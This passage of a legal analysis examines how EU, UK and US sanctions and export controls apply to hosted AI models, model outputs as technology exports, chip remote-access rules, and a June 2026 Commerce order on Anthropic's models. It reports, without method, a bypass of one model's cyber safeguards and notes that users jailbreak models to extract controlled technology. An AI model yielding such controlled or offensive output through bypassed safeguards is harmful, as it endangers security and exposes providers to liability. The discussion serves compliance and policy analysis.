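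Article 5n(9b) contains a derogation under which an authority may approve AI and computing services that are strictly necessary for Russian nationals to contribute to international open-source projects. Because the ban does not cover individuals, the derogation seems most useful where the recipient is an institution, such as a Russian institute whose programmers maintain part of a widely used program and need a coding model through the institute's account. "Strictly necessary" is a high bar. The Commission reads the term in Article 5n's legal-defence exemptions as meaning that there is no other way to achieve the purpose. If an authority applied that reading here, programmers who could do the work without a model would have trouble meeting it.

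Each authorisation is also valid only in the member state that issued it, so a group that serves the same customer from Ireland and Germany has to apply in both. The Commission accepts that an authority can bundle similar services to one Russian client. But EU authorities cannot issue general licences for a whole class of users, as OFAC and the British government can, because the Court of Justice requires them to assess cases one by one. An EU authority therefore could not copy OFAC's licence for internet communications with Iran. The Council would have to write an exemption into the regulation.

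### How much weight the Commission's answers carry

The Commission's answers do not bind courts. National courts hear the cases, and the Court of Justice has final authority over what the regulation means. In *Jemerak*, for example, the Court held that a notary who is legally obliged to authenticate a property sale, and acts independently without advising either side, is not providing legal advice. The Commission's answer on notaries still begins with "yes" but now includes a qualification that follows the judgment.

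The answer on AI services looks much safer to rely on. Article 5n(1)(g) refers to access to models, and a hosted language model behind an API is the most obvious example. A provider would need a very unusual argument to persuade a court that the article does not cover it. A company that had read the answer could also hardly plead that it had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

The case is weaker where the Commission adds detail that the regulation lacks, or where a provider extends an answer to something like a spam filter. In these situations, a careful company would ask the national authority in writing. The reply would not bind the Court of Justice either, but would be useful evidence of good faith.

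### Later packages and Belarus

The EU adopted two more packages by the end of July 2026, and neither seems to have loosened the AI ban. The twentieth, adopted in April, added managed security services to Article 5n. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU's 20th Russia Sanctions Package*, that ban took effect on 25 May 2026 and covers incident handling, penetration testing, security audits and related advice. A company that uses a model internally to look for flaws in a Russian customer's network, and sends the customer only a report, would now be supplying a banned security service, even if it could argue that it never gave the customer access to the model.

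Covington's *EU Adopts 21st Package of Russia Sanctions, Extends Belarus Sanctions* (2026) reports no change to the AI ban in the July package. The package did amend some derogations to keep internet infrastructure in Russia running for the general public, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026). The changes that Covington describes concern exports for civilian communications networks, so they do not seem to cover a chatbot, which people use over a network but which is not part of one.

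New names on the asset-freeze lists may matter more. In July the EU listed VK, a large Russian social media and technology company, and Sistema, a conglomerate with an electronics business. Covington says the restrictions also cover entities that a listed party owns at least 50% of or otherwise controls. They would therefore apply to a foreign subsidiary of VK even if nothing it did benefited Russia. The EU's control test can also cover a company that OFAC's 50 Percent Rule does not, so screening against the American list is not enough for the Irish subsidiary.

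The services ban for Belarus is narrower. The Official Journal of the European Union (2024) describes it as covering the Belarusian state, its public bodies, corporations or agencies, and anyone acting on their behalf or at their direction, so it does not cover an ordinary private company in Minsk. *EU Adopts 20th Package Against Russia & Parallel Sanctions On Belarus* (Gergondet, 2026) notes that the April 2026 changes added managed security services and tourism to the Belarusian list, and refers to catch-all controls on services to the Russian and Belarusian governments. The Irish subsidiary would therefore need authorisation at the very least to serve a Belarusian ministry, whether or not the Belarusian list names AI services. The provider should check Article 1jc of the Belarus regulation before applying for authorisation, because an outright ban would leave fewer grounds for approval.

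### British rules on software

The British government amended its Russia sanctions in April 2025 to add Chapter 4N, which restricts "sectoral software and technology" as defined in Schedule 3IA of the regulations. Anyone covered by the rules needs a licence or an exception to make such software available to a person connected with Russia or for use in Russia, to transfer it there, or to provide related technical assistance, finance or brokering.

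The UK government's *Complying with sectoral software sanctions* (2025) includes downloads, software as a service and access through an app among its examples of transferring software or making it available by intangible means. A provider can therefore make hosted software available even though the program never leaves its servers. If a hosted model is the kind of software that Schedule 3IA lists, the British subsidiary cannot avoid the ban by keeping the weights in Ireland.

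The UK rules bind everyone in the UK, UK nationals anywhere, and companies formed under UK law, including their foreign branches. A British company's foreign subsidiary is a separate legal entity, but its British employees are still bound. The UK defines customers more broadly than the EU does, because a person "connected with Russia" can be an individual who ordinarily lives there. For example, the Irish subsidiary may serve a freelance designer in Kazan, but the British subsidiary may not if the product is on the list.

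Chapter 4N is organised by type of software, and the guidance does not name AI models as a type. One listed type is business enterprise software, which ordinarily means the programs a company uses to run its finances, stock, staff or customer records. A general-purpose chatbot probably falls outside this category. It can help with any of those jobs, but so can a spreadsheet or a search engine, and treating every general tool as enterprise software would read the term too broadly.

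That view becomes harder to defend as the provider adds features. An AI agent that connects to a company's accounts, approves purchases and keeps the stock records does what enterprise software does, and the provider may well advertise it that way. Design tools raise a similar question because both the American determination and the EU's separate software ban cover industrial design programs. A provider should therefore compare any product for engineers with the definitions in Schedule 3IA.

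The rules do not cover information in the public domain, but this exclusion will rarely apply to hosted models. Under the guidance, technology is not in the public domain if people need a password to access it or must get it from a supplier who controls its supply. Most chatbots use accounts that the provider can close.

### British bans on professional services

Britain's Russia regulations also ban providing certain professional services to persons connected with Russia. These include accounting, auditing, advertising, business and management consulting, public relations, architecture, engineering, and IT consultancy and design. Legal advice has separate rules. The UK list has no category for AI either.

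Whether providing access to a model counts as one of these services may depend on how the provider offers it. Suppose the British subsidiary gives a Russian company an account and the company asks the model for a marketing plan. A consultant who wrote that plan would be breaking the ban. The subsidiary could argue that it supplied a tool and the customer did the consulting, much as a company that sells accounting textbooks does not do the reader's accounts. That argument is fairly persuasive for a general chatbot, whose provider does not know or choose the task. It is much less persuasive for a product sold as an "AI management consultant", or where the provider's own staff set up the model to do a particular job for the customer.

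A general-purpose chatbot probably does not in itself fall into any UK category of prohibited services, though some ways of selling and using one do. This is an inference from categories written for other services, and the government could prohibit it by adding AI to the list, as the EU did.

### The general licence that ran out

The British government temporarily eased Chapter 4N with a general licence for business enterprise software. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/27* (2025) says that the licence took effect on 21 July 2025 and that the unit extended it past its original October expiry to give more time for licensing. A new version followed on 1 April 2026.

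The terms of that version, in the UK government's *General Trade Licence Russia Sanctions* (2026), were narrow. A provider could serve a multinational client headquartered outside Russia, even if a Russian subsidiary also used the software, as long as the subsidiary was not the predominant user. The contract had to predate 23 April 2025 or be an ancillary contract needed to carry out one that did. The provider also had to register within 20 days of first using the licence and keep records for four years after the end of the year in which it made them.

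The licence was valid until 30 October 2026, and it seems to have lapsed without a successor. By 19 November, the UK government's *Notices to exporters*, which had announced the earlier versions, listed three notices from October and November, covering a pause in a classification service, wider export licences for military and dual-use goods, and proposed changes to export controls. An early renewal is possible, because the list gives several summer notices by number alone, but the government announced the previous extension, in October 2025, only four days before the expiry date. Unless it finds a replacement, a provider that relied on the licence should assume it has lapsed and apply for its own.

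The Department for Business and Trade has three licensing bodies, each for different activities. A contract that combines enterprise software with consulting may therefore need more than one application.

### The Moscow contract under the three regimes

Under EU law, the Irish subsidiary must refuse the Moscow engineering company's request for API access to a hosted model. The company is established in Russia, and the Commission gives this kind of access as an example of a prohibited service. It does not matter that the company is privately owned and has no state contracts, and no derogation applies on these facts. If a company from the EU or a partner country owned or jointly controlled the customer, the subsidiary could apply to the Irish authorities for an authorisation, which they could refuse.

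The British subsidiary should also refuse, though the legal grounds are less certain. The Moscow company is connected with Russia and intends to build the model into design software. If that software falls under Schedule 3IA, helping to develop it could be technical assistance, and the provider knows the purpose from the start. The British bans on engineering services and IT consultancy raise the same problems for this contract as the American ones. The subsidiary could contest each point, but signing the contract to test them would be unwise. The old general licence would not have helped, since the customer is not part of a multinational with headquarters elsewhere.

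If the same company wants only a chatbot to translate its letters, the three regimes diverge.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest rule | Bans on IT consultancy and on cloud services for certain software | Article 5n(1)(g), on AI services | Chapter 4N, on listed software; bans on professional services |
| Does the ban name AI? | No | Yes | No |
| Private individuals in Russia | Covered, for the listed services | Not covered | Covered, for the listed software and services |
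| General licences | Available | Not available; each member state decides case by case | Available, but the one for enterprise software seems to have lapsed |
| API access for use in design software | Refuse without a specific licence | Refuse | Refuse without a licence |
| Chatbot for translating letters | Probably lawful | Prohibited | Probably lawful |

Under sanctions alone, the American or British company could probably sell the translation chatbot, but the Irish one could not. The group would still have to keep the Irish company out of the sale entirely, serve the customer from outside the EU, and ensure that no EU citizen on its staff worked on the account, even in California. Most providers would not think this worth the trouble for one customer's correspondence.

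## When access or an answer counts as an export of technology

A provider that has found no sanctions obstacle to a customer still has to consider export controls. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, both the remote use of the software and the answer sent back could count as exports. BIS has held since 2009 that operating software remotely is not an export of that software. But the answer leaves the country, so a customer with lawful access can still receive an answer that needed a licence.

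### Export, release and deemed export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States in its definition of an export, so emailing a drawing to Oslo counts as much as mailing it. The deemed export rule, which covers releases to foreign persons inside the United States, applies to technology and source code (the form of a program that programmers write and read) but not to object code (the compiled form that a computer runs).

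Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing, in the United States or abroad. Using a controlled machine without learning how it is made is not a release. Causing a release requires the same authorisation as an export, so a company that gives a foreign colleague the password to a folder of controlled drawings has to treat this like sending the drawings.

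A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or someone with protected status such as a refugee. The EAR treat a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade regulations. The ITAR are stricter and treat a release of technical data as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. If an engineer was a Chinese citizen and later became a Canadian one, BIS considers only Canada, while the State Department also considers China.

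### Why BIS treats online use as a service

The first of BIS's three opinions on cloud computing responded to a company that asked about renting out computing capacity. BIS (2009) reasoned that the service was outside the EAR because the company was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. The company therefore did not have to ask its customers' nationality.

BIS attached some limits. Sending customers software to connect to the service is an export unless the software is publicly available or otherwise outside the EAR. Non-public manuals and technical advice on using the service are also subject to the EAR. The weapons rules for US persons still apply if the company knows that its service will directly assist a missile, chemical or biological weapons project. BIS also reminded the company that it might need a licence from OFAC, which is the main obstacle to serving someone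 in Tehran.

BIS issued a second opinion, listed as *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*, on 11 January 2011. It concerned foreign employees who maintain a cloud provider's servers in the United States and may see customers' controlled data as they work. BIS concluded that the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, so it made no deemed export when these employees monitored or screened that data.

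The third opinion covers the service most like a chatbot. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerns online stores whose customers use an application, with all its features, on the store's servers and never download it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user only sends data to the server and gets processed data back. Foreign government users could therefore run certain restricted encryption software on an American server without a licence. However, BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

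Lawyers disagreed about how helpful these opinions were. DeButts (2014) thought the third completed the guidance on how companies could offer software and storage across borders without export authorisation. Nixon Peabody (2011), writing before that opinion, pointed out that the first two covered few scenarios and left users responsible for compliance. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found BIS's 2009 reasoning a little at odds with normal concepts of exporting and its second attempt inconclusive.

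A hosted model closely matches the 2014 facts because its weights never leave the server. By that reasoning, the Singapore company's programmers can use the API without the provider exporting the model to Singapore. The provider does export any phone app or code library it sends to customers, but these usually have a low classification or are publicly available.

The opinions are only letters about stated facts, and BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different obligations. The Commerce Department seemed to take a contrary position in June 2026, when it required licences for foreign nationals to receive two of Anthropic's models. A provider can reasonably rely on the opinions for an ordinary model, but they don't guarantee the outcome.

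### Computing power for Chinese companies

The opinions also allowed a Chinese company to rent chips that it could not lawfully import, as long as the chips were in a third country. BIS has since restricted this in two steps, mostly by regulating the chips and the people who run them.

In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) updated the opinions for advanced chips used to train AI models. It covers training for parties headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. Three activities may need a licence:

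- exporting or transferring the chips to a data centre operator that will use them for such training;
- changing the use or user of chips that an operator already has, so that they serve such training;
- as a US person, providing any support or service that may assist such training.

In each case, the licence requirement depends on knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models even if the company had not broken any rules.

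The third activity is the most important for a model provider. An ordinary API request doesn't train a model, but many providers also offer fine-tuning, in which they train an existing model further on a customer's data. If the Singapore company wanted to fine-tune a model for its Chinese parent, and the provider knew that the parent worked for a military intelligence service, the provider would need a licence to do the fine-tuning, even if the weights stayed on its own servers.

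The second step was an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it aimed to align the rules on remote access with those on physical shipment. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Unlike the 2025 statement, this rule does not require knowledge of a weapons or intelligence purpose.

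Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to rate chips. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The threshold can apply across linked data centres that share work. A data centre that starts serving such customers after it receives the chips also needs a licence, and one that was already serving them before the rule has 90 days to get a licence. BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

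The rule regulates chip transfers and does not classify the use of a data centre as an export. Wiley, a law firm, concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has narrowed its earlier position but not overturned it.

It is unclear how far the rule covers selling answers through an API. BIS refers to direct and indirect access to computing power, and lists both training and running advanced models as concerns. A provider could argue that its customers buy a model's output and never control the chips. Under either reading, the Singapore company's programmers would fall far below the threshold on their own. A provider with many large Chinese-owned customers on its Irish servers has more reason to worry, since it might have to count their use together. BIS is taking comments until January 2027 and could clarify the point.

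### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House text defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, according to the summary on Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. According to BillTrack50, the access must also pose a serious risk to national security. The bill would let BIS write rules requiring licences, but would not itself require anyone to get one.

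The Senate version, which Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons introduced in December 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025), is narrower. According to a comparison by the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*), it covers only items on the Commerce Control List, only users linked to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computers on which customers run their own software. A chatbot is software as a service, where the customer uses a finished program, so the Senate bill would not cover it.

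The House definition appears to cover software as a service, so IAPS thinks it could give BIS clear authority to control access to American AI models. IAPS recommends that the Senate take a middle course by adding managed platforms on which customers train or run models. That wording might cover a provider's fine-tuning API even if it did not cover the provider's chatbot.

Both bills were with the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, and neither seems to have moved since. They will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

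The bills are some evidence of what the law currently allows. In Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the sponsors said that the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, does not explicitly address remote access. That supports the reading in BIS's opinions, though sponsors tend to emphasise the gap they want to fill. A court could still decide that BIS already had the power and chose not to use it.

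### Whether the content of an answer decides

BIS's three opinions do not exempt a model's answer from export controls, because they concern the software and computing capacity that users operate remotely. BIS expressly left open the possibility that technology might be exported during that use.

The main argument for controlling answers is that the EAR's definition of technology does not depend on who produced the information, and neither does the ITAR's similar definition of technical data. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a schematic for a missile guidance system is controlled whether a human engineer drew it or a model generated it. It also reports tests in which public models produced information that was probably ITAR-controlled.

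The provider seems to have released technology by answering the engineer, even though it had no drawing of the turbine part in its files and the answer did not exist until the engineer asked. It could object that one can only release what one has. But the same objection would apply to a human consultant who works out a new design during a telephone call with a foreign client, and the consultant has plainly released technology.

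Accuracy is a more serious difficulty. Models sometimes produce detailed specifications that are wrong, and a casting temperature that would ruin a part is hardly information necessary to make it. A provider may therefore need to know whether an answer is correct to tell whether it is controlled. BIS has not explained how it would treat a plausible but useless answer. A provider would be unwise to assume that errors take an answer outside the controls, particularly since an answer with one wrong specification may have all the others right.

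Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when *Just Security* published its analysis. The text of the regulations favours controlling outputs according to their content, and there is no strong argument against that reading, but no decision has addressed it.

### What "required" leaves out

Most technical answers are not controlled, even when they are about a controlled product. Many entries on the Commerce Control List cover only technology "required" for the listed item, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for the characteristics that put the item on the list.

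The British and EU lists use the same idea, and the UK government's guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology* gives an example. A converter that turns analogue signals into digital ones is controlled if it works from -55 to 125 degrees Celsius. The production method is not controlled if the manufacturer makes converters with an ordinary temperature range in the same way, but a method unique to the extended range is controlled, even when someone later uses it to make an ordinary converter.

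The same distinction applies to the California engineer's request. An explanation of why turbine blades need cooling, or help with the stress formula for a rotating disc, applies to every turbine, so neither is likely to be "required" for the controlled part. The casting conditions that let the part survive temperatures above the limit on the list probably are "required". A long conversation can move from the first kind of answer to the second without any obvious change of subject.

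The limit does not apply everywhere. The British nuclear controls, for example, can cover technology that is not "required". The weapons rules described earlier can also apply to information that is not on any list.

### Published information and new answers

The EAR also exclude published information. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology is published when someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. Examples include library books, conferences open to the interested public, subscriptions available to anyone, and public websites. Separate exclusions cover patents and teaching in an academic institution's catalogue courses.

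If the model reproduces a passage from a published textbook, the passage remains outside the EAR, even if it concerns a controlled turbine part. This exclusion probably covers a large share of model output about engineering, since much of it comes from public sources.

A combination of published facts is harder to judge. *Just Security* argues that a model can synthesise scattered public information into guidance that no source contains, and that this guidance is not necessarily published. That seems right if the model calculates a new set of dimensions, because nobody has made those dimensions public. It is less convincing if the model collects five steps from five public papers and puts them in order, because each step is published and a careful reader could have compiled the same list. A provider would have a decent case that the second answer counts as published, though it might have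 to find the five papers to prove it.

The safest assumption is probably that a chatbot's answer to an individual user is not published, and *Just Security* reaches the same conclusion. The provider might argue that the chatbot publishes everything it produces because anyone can open an account, and the EAR do count some subscriptions as publication. But journal subscribers all get the same articles, while the chatbot answers one user's request. The provider also restricts who can subscribe when it blocks embargoed countries, which it has good reason to do.

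The ITAR's public domain exclusion covers only information available through listed channels, such as bookshops and public libraries, so information can count as published under the EAR and still not qualify. BIS still controls certain files for making firearms after they are posted online, if a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer could use them directly. The fundamental research exclusion covers technology that arises from research meant for publication, not technology released to help conduct it, so a foreign scientist's plan to publish the results does not exempt controlled technology that the provider supplies for the project.

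### Who the exporter is

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority from a principal party in interest to determine and control the sending of the item abroad. A principal party in interest is someone who receives the primary benefit of the transaction, in money or otherwise.

In 2009, BIS applied these definitions to foreign customers who exported their own stored data or the results of their own computations. The customer received the primary benefit but could not be the exporter because it was not in the United States. The cloud provider was not the exporter either unless it acted as the customer's agent, so without that relationship there was no exporter.

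*Just Security* argues that this reasoning does not extend to a chatbot's answers, although model providers would naturally like it to, and that the exporter is the company that develops and deploys the model. That company chooses who gets access and which safeguards to use. The user cannot be the exporter, because the user is the foreign recipient whose access creates the need for a licence.

*Just Security* has the stronger argument on this. The company that BIS advised in 2009 could not see which application a customer ran, and the customer supplied the data. An AI provider, by contrast, supplies the model that generates the technical information and can often read the conversation. It also receives money from paying users, though BIS might find it harder to identify the primary benefit of a free account. The provider is therefore most likely the exporter of technology that its model adds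 to a conversation, but probably not of technology that the customer puts in and gets back.

If a US citizen in Texas asks for the same information and then emails it to Oslo, the citizen is the exporter. The provider exported nothing, because its answer went to a US person inside the country.

*Just Security* adds that a provider may still be liable when a user tricks the model into answering through a "jailbreak", because civil penalties do not depend on intent. A provider may also have made a deemed export if a foreign employee in the United States tests an unreleased model without safeguards and it produces controlled technology. To manage this employee risk, *Just Security* recommends a technology control plan with logs, staff screening and training, like those universities and defence companies already use.

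### British and EU rules on remote access

Under the UK guidance, whether a transfer of technology needs a licence depends on the locations of the exporter and the intended recipient, not the location of the server. An engineer in Leeds can store controlled drawings on a server in Texas without a licence if only people in the UK ever open them. The engineer's company needs a licence before a colleague opens them in Delhi, because that would transfer technology to India.

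This would treat the British subsidiary's answers much as the EAR treat those of its American parent when the reader is abroad. If staff in London control the service, the subsidiary could not avoid a licence by generating controlled answers in Ireland and sending them to India. It also could not easily rely on the public domain exclusion for a new answer, because the guidance does not treat password-protected material as public domain.

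However, the guidance dates from 2021 and was written for companies that share documents. It makes the owner of the technology, not the service provider, responsible for compliance. That works for drawings that a customer uploads but works badly for a chatbot's answer. Many providers' terms give the user ownership of the output, so the recipient would be responsible for the provider's transfer. A regulator is unlikely to accept that, so the subsidiary should assume that it is responsible for what its model adds.

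The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) defines exports to include transmitting software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory, and making it available in electronic form to people there. The exporter is whoever decides to transmit it or make it available. This definition suits a chatbot better than the American one because it has no test of primary benefit. If a user in India received a controlled answer, the exporter would be the Irish subsidiary, which decides to offer the service.

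The regulation does not settle whether a company makes software available when it lets foreign customers use it on the company's servers. The wording is broad enough to support that reading, and BIS's opinions have no authority in Europe. The question matters little at present for ordinary language models, because their software does not seem to fall under any entry on the EU list, but it could matter for specialised design programs that do.

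The EU also controls technical assistance, which includes instruction, advice and the transmission of working knowledge by electronic means. A model that guides a user through repairing a listed machine could be providing such assistance. The provider needs an authorisation if a national authority has told it that the items may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. If the provider is aware of such a use without having been told, it must notify the authority, which decides whether an authorisation is needed. Few chatbot providers will know enough about an anonymous user to have the awareness that triggers these rules or the British controls on technical assistance.

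The sharpest difference between the regimes concerns foreigners at home and citizens abroad:

| Who reads a controlled answer | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign citizen living in the provider's country on a work visa | Deemed export to the home country | No licence, unless for weapons of mass destruction outside the UK | No export; assistance rules can cover short-term visitors |
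| The provider's own citizen, travelling abroad | Export to the country of travel | Transfer to the country of travel | Export, if outside the EU |

In each of these cases, a licence may still be unnecessary for a particular country or item. Companies in Great Britain also need a licence for transfers to the EU, but those in Northern Ireland generally do not need one for dual-use technology.

### The engineer in California

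The engineer is a foreign person because a work visa does not grant permanent residence. If the answer contains controlled technology about the turbine part, the provider makes a deemed export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Whether that needs a licence depends on the country and the technology. *Just Security* notes that a provider may not need one for a Canadian when it would for a national of another country. For technology for an engine's hot section, where the gases are hottest, BIS requires a licence for nearly every destination except Canada, so the provider would need one even for a German engineer. If the part belongs to a military engine under the ITAR, the provider has to consider every citizenship the engineer has ever held.

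The provider knows only that the request came from a Californian address. BIS's 2009 advice that a cloud provider need not ask about nationality concerned the supply of computing capacity, not technology, so it does not help the provider here. Ignorance is also not a defence to civil liability.

The provider may therefore answer from published textbooks and explain general turbine engineering. It should not supply non-public design or production details that are "required" for the controlled part unless it has obtained a licence or established that the engineer does not need one. In practice, a provider that does not check nationality has to treat every user in the United States as a possible foreign person for this kind of answer. This inconveniences the many American engineers who could lawfully receive it, but the provider can serve them through accounts that verify their status.

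If the same engineer lived in Manchester and used the British subsidiary's service, British law would not require a licence for an answer read there, unless the answer was for weapons of mass destruction abroad. But opening the saved conversation during a holiday in India would probably transfer the technology to India. American law could still apply to an answer that the parent's model generated in the United States.

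### A controlled answer to the Moscow company

Sanctions already prohibit the Moscow company's API contract. If the model gave the company controlled design data, the provider would also be breaking export controls. Sending the answer to Moscow is an ordinary export, so the deemed export rule and nationality are irrelevant here. Since 2022 BIS has required a licence to send anything on the Commerce Control List to Russia, with limited exceptions, and it refuses most applications. The provider also knows that the customer designs machinery, so it could hardly claim that it didn't foresee such an answer.

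An American company could probably sell the same customer a chatbot for its correspondence without breaching sanctions, but using it to translate technical documents may raise export-control questions. Suppose one of the customer's employees pastes in a Russian-language turbine manual and asks for an English version. BIS's 2009 reasoning applies fairly well here, because the customer already has the technology and gets it back in another language, so the provider is probably not the exporter. If the model then corrects a tolerance in the manual at the employee's request, the provider has added technology of its own and would need a licence if that technology is controlled.

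Using the Irish servers would not reliably avoid American law. For a destination such as Russia, the EAR also generally cover foreign-made technology if controlled US technology makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. For certain sensitive turbine technology, any American share is enough, even if someone abroad only consulted the American technology. Nobody can practically work out what share of a model's answer comes from controlled American sources, so the provider should assume that the EAR apply. The Irish subsidiary would also breach the EU's ban on supplying dual-use technology to Russia, in addition to the ban on AI services.

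## The June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models

BIS's cloud opinions suggest that a provider is not exporting when a foreigner uses its hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite position. It sent Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive its two newest models. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, and Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June.

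### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend software. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. The safety of selling Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on its safeguards.

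The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The main requirement was that Anthropic get an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

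If using a model counts as receiving it, that wording covers everyone outside the United States, including American citizens on holiday, and foreign persons inside the country, including Anthropic's own employees on work visas. The person in Tehran, the Moscow company, the programmers in Singapore and the engineer in California would all have needed a licence to use Fable 5, whatever they asked. The Tehran user would have needed it in addition to OFAC's permission to translate the letter.

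Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

Both sides agree that someone outside Anthropic had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious the failure was and how Anthropic responded. Anthropic says the way around was found by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

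David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gives the fullest version of the government's account, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He says that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He describes the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness".

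Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company described the bypass as narrow. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

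After two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic said it had set its filters to block some harmless work as a safety margin, and that the bypass had unlocked only work within that margin. It then trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

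Anthropic has a stronger argument than the government about what this bypass added. Its claim about other models is specific enough for outsiders to test, and the government has not published evidence against it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But both the centre's view and the test results reached the public through Anthropic, which had the most to gain from them.

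Officials could still have had reason to worry on 12 June, because within three days of launch someone had found a gap in the filters on a model with rare offensive abilities. Anthropic concedes that perfect resistance is probably impossible and expects someone to eventually find a method that defeats the safeguards broadly.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, separates two tests a government might apply: whether a model gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere, and whether it has a sensitive capability at all. If Anthropic's results are right, the letter is hard to defend on the first test. The second test supports the letter better but would cover nearly every leading model. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, so it does not seem to have applied the second test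 consistently either.

It also remains unclear whether Anthropic refused a request to act first, since the company did not address that claim in either of its posts. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had sought a voluntary pause and how long it had then waited (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

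Some reports suggest a different motive for the order. A single-source report said a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though according to Hoefer, Anthropic says the government never raised this. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) refers to US concern about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Concern about Chinese access would explain a ban on foreigners better than the bypass does. An American criminal could also have used the bypass, yet the letter did not require a licence for American users at home.

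Some of Anthropic's supporters suspected the export letter was punishment, because the company was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. A California judge called the label unlawful retaliation in August (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), while a divided federal appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling concerns the export letter.

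### Section 4817 and emerging technology

One of the two legal grounds the letter cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, including through interim controls. As an example of an interim control, the statute mentions notifying one person that a licence is required, so an is-informed letter is an acceptable form.

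The difficulty arises before the letter, because Section 4817 is about technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process with public notice. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process before treating the two models as emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it could skip it. Commerce could answer that an interim control is meant for emergencies and would be useless if it had to wait for public comments. That is a fair point about timing, but the section seems to speed up only the imposition of a control, not the identification of the technology.

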